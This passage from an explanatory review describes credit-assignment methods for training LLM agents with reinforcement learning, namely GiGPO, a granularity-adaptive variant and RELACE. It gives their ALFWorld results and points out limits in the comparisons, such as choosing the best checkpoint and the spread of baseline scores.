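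Other methods build on GiGPO, a 2025 algorithm that compares actions taken after the same observation in different attempts. These comparisons are more specific than GRPO's but noisier, because few attempts pass through the same point. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit from both kinds of comparison. It gives more weight to the local comparison when the model assigned its response a low probability, which suggests that the model had real alternatives at that point.

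On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text with at most 50 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 96.9% of the time. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, and shuffling the weights among the steps lowered success to 88.5%. The test had 128 tasks, so the lead over the fixed mixture is about five tasks, and only one model was trained. The 96.9% is also the best result from 60 checkpoints, though the last checkpoint reached 96.1%.

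*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) adapts hindsight credit assignment. After an attempt ends, the method shows the model the outcome and recalculates the probability of each action it took. The ratio of this hindsight probability to the original one measures how much the outcome changes the model's assessment of the action. The language model itself computes the hindsight probability, so there is no separate network to train, and the method limits the ratio to keep rare actions from receiving extreme credit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 96.4% on ALFWorld, 5.5 percentage points above the GiGPO score used for comparison.

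That margin depends on which GiGPO result is used for comparison. Published ALFWorld scores for GiGPO with a model of this size range from 86.7% to 93.3%, depending on the software version and how much history the agent sees. This range is wider than the gain either paper reports over its closest comparison.
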